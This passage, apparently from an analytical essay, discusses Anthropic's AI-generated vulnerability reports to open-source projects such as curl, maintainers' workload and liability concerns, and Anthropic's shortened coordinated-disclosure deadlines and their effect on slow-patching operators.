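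Fixing a flaw in secret takes extra work. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, explained that maintainers who keep a flaw private until they have fixed it can't use their public code repository or its automatic tests, or ask the wider community to review the patch. He wrote that volunteers now fix flaws this way a hundred times a month.

He therefore welcomed curl's decision in October to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, like other bugs. He admitted that a critical flaw left in public for months might help attackers, but curl's policy doesn't cover critical flaws. Following the policy, Stenberg put all 45 of Anthropic's findings on curl's public issue list, a few at a time to avoid overloading his team. This seems to conflict with OSS Scanner's terms, which Cornelißen says require maintainers to keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw. Stenberg did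 not mention any objection from Anthropic.

Stenberg also found the reports too long, however simple the problem was, and said people still wrote much better ones. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. Most of the bugs were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

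Curl's team nevertheless dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, whereas maintainers overall have patched one in eight. But curl's team is experienced and has a well-established process for handling security reports. Two people maintaining a library in the evenings could hardly do the same.

Anthropic has a good answer to the charge that it is forcing work on volunteers. Nobody has to enrol, maintainers had asked for the unreviewed findings, and Anthropic openly warns overloaded projects that the service isn't meant for them. A maintainer who wants to see all the findings and has time to check them has little reason to wait for one of Anthropic's six firms to review them first.

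OSS Scanner does less for projects that don't enrol. Cornelißen argued that it helps the projects that need it least, such as OpenSSL and curl, while a library with two maintainers waits for someone at Anthropic to have time for its flaws. The service might help such libraries indirectly if the firms shift time from the stronger projects to the weaker ones. Anthropic has not said whether it plans to have them do this.

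Cornelißen also criticised the terms of the service. They make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch before changing anything, warn that a patch may be incomplete or break something, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000. If a maintainer accepted a patch like the backwards one for curl and it caused damage in thousands of products, the project could recover almost nothing from Anthropic.

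The cap on this free service is in keeping with open-source tradition. Developers generally offer their software "as is", as Bressers emphasised, and promise users nothing if it fails. But a volunteer who gives away code is in a different position from a large company that gives away reports it hasn't had time to check, and the maintainers' reputation will suffer most if a bad patch gets through.

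Having no deadline is fairer to maintainers, who shouldn't have to rush to fix a flaw that may not be real. But a real flaw can sit unread in a long bundle of reports, and the software's users would have no way of knowing about it.

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers check the influx of reports and fix the flaws, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Anthropic was one of seven funders, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). A volunteer can use Claude to shorten a long report or draft a fix, but still needs time to check the result.

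### Less time before publication

On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it would shorten the time maintainers have before it publishes the flaws it reports. From 1 January 2027, they will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, down from 90 days for both. Reports already in progress on that date keep their existing deadlines.

Anthropic shortened two other periods. If maintainers don't respond to a report, it will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing the full technical details. It still allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

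Anthropic wrote that the 90-day limit assumed people would need a long time to write a fix and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Models can now help write fixes, and they have made it much riskier to assume that nobody else will find the flaw. If Claude can find it, another model probably can too, and a criminal who finds it won't observe any deadline. A long period of secrecy then mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

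Anthropic said it was seeing more of these rediscoveries but published no figures. Stenberg similarly thought someone else would probably have reported curl's 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, though more slowly. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. The reasoning for shorter deadlines is plausible, but it would be easier to judge with data on how often and how soon rediscovery happens.

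Some serious flaws have passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic publishing them. It has given their maintainers another 30 days and will begin publishing the reports in January, but it did not say how many there are. Thirty days may be enough for maintainers who start at once, since Anthropic reported in May that patches took two weeks on average. However, that average covers only patched flaws, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still open.

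Organisations that install patches slowly, especially OT operators, face a different risk. Suppose the pump controller contains a flawed library and the library's maintainers release a patch after two weeks. In the hypothetical schedule used earlier for the pump, testing, approval and the wait for a maintenance stop take another 30 weeks, so the town installs the patch on day 224. Anthropic would share the full details on day 59 under the old rule and on day 44 under the new one. The town would therefore be exposed to attackers with those details for 180 days under the new rule, up from 165.

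In that case, the change makes a bad situation slightly worse. The change matters more if the maintainers are slow. If they need 90 days to write the patch, the old deadline would have kept the flaw private until the patch was ready. Under the new deadline, a serious flaw would be public for 60 days before the manufacturer had a patch to test.

Anthropic has made an exception for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. In these cases it will agree on a schedule with the vendor. This should work well if the flaw is in the vendor's own code, because Anthropic then knows whom to ask. It is harder to apply to a shared library, which may run in both a pump and a million web servers. A longer wait might protect the pump, but it would also delay telling the web servers' owners about a flaw they could fix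 in an afternoon.

The new deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings. If a person later confirms one, Anthropic will presumably treat it like any other reviewed flaw and give it the shorter deadline.

Publication can also help operators who patch slowly. Once the details are public, security companies can watch for attempts to exploit the flaw, and the manufacturer can tell customers which connections to block. The town would benefit only if someone there, or a company it pays, was reading the warnings.
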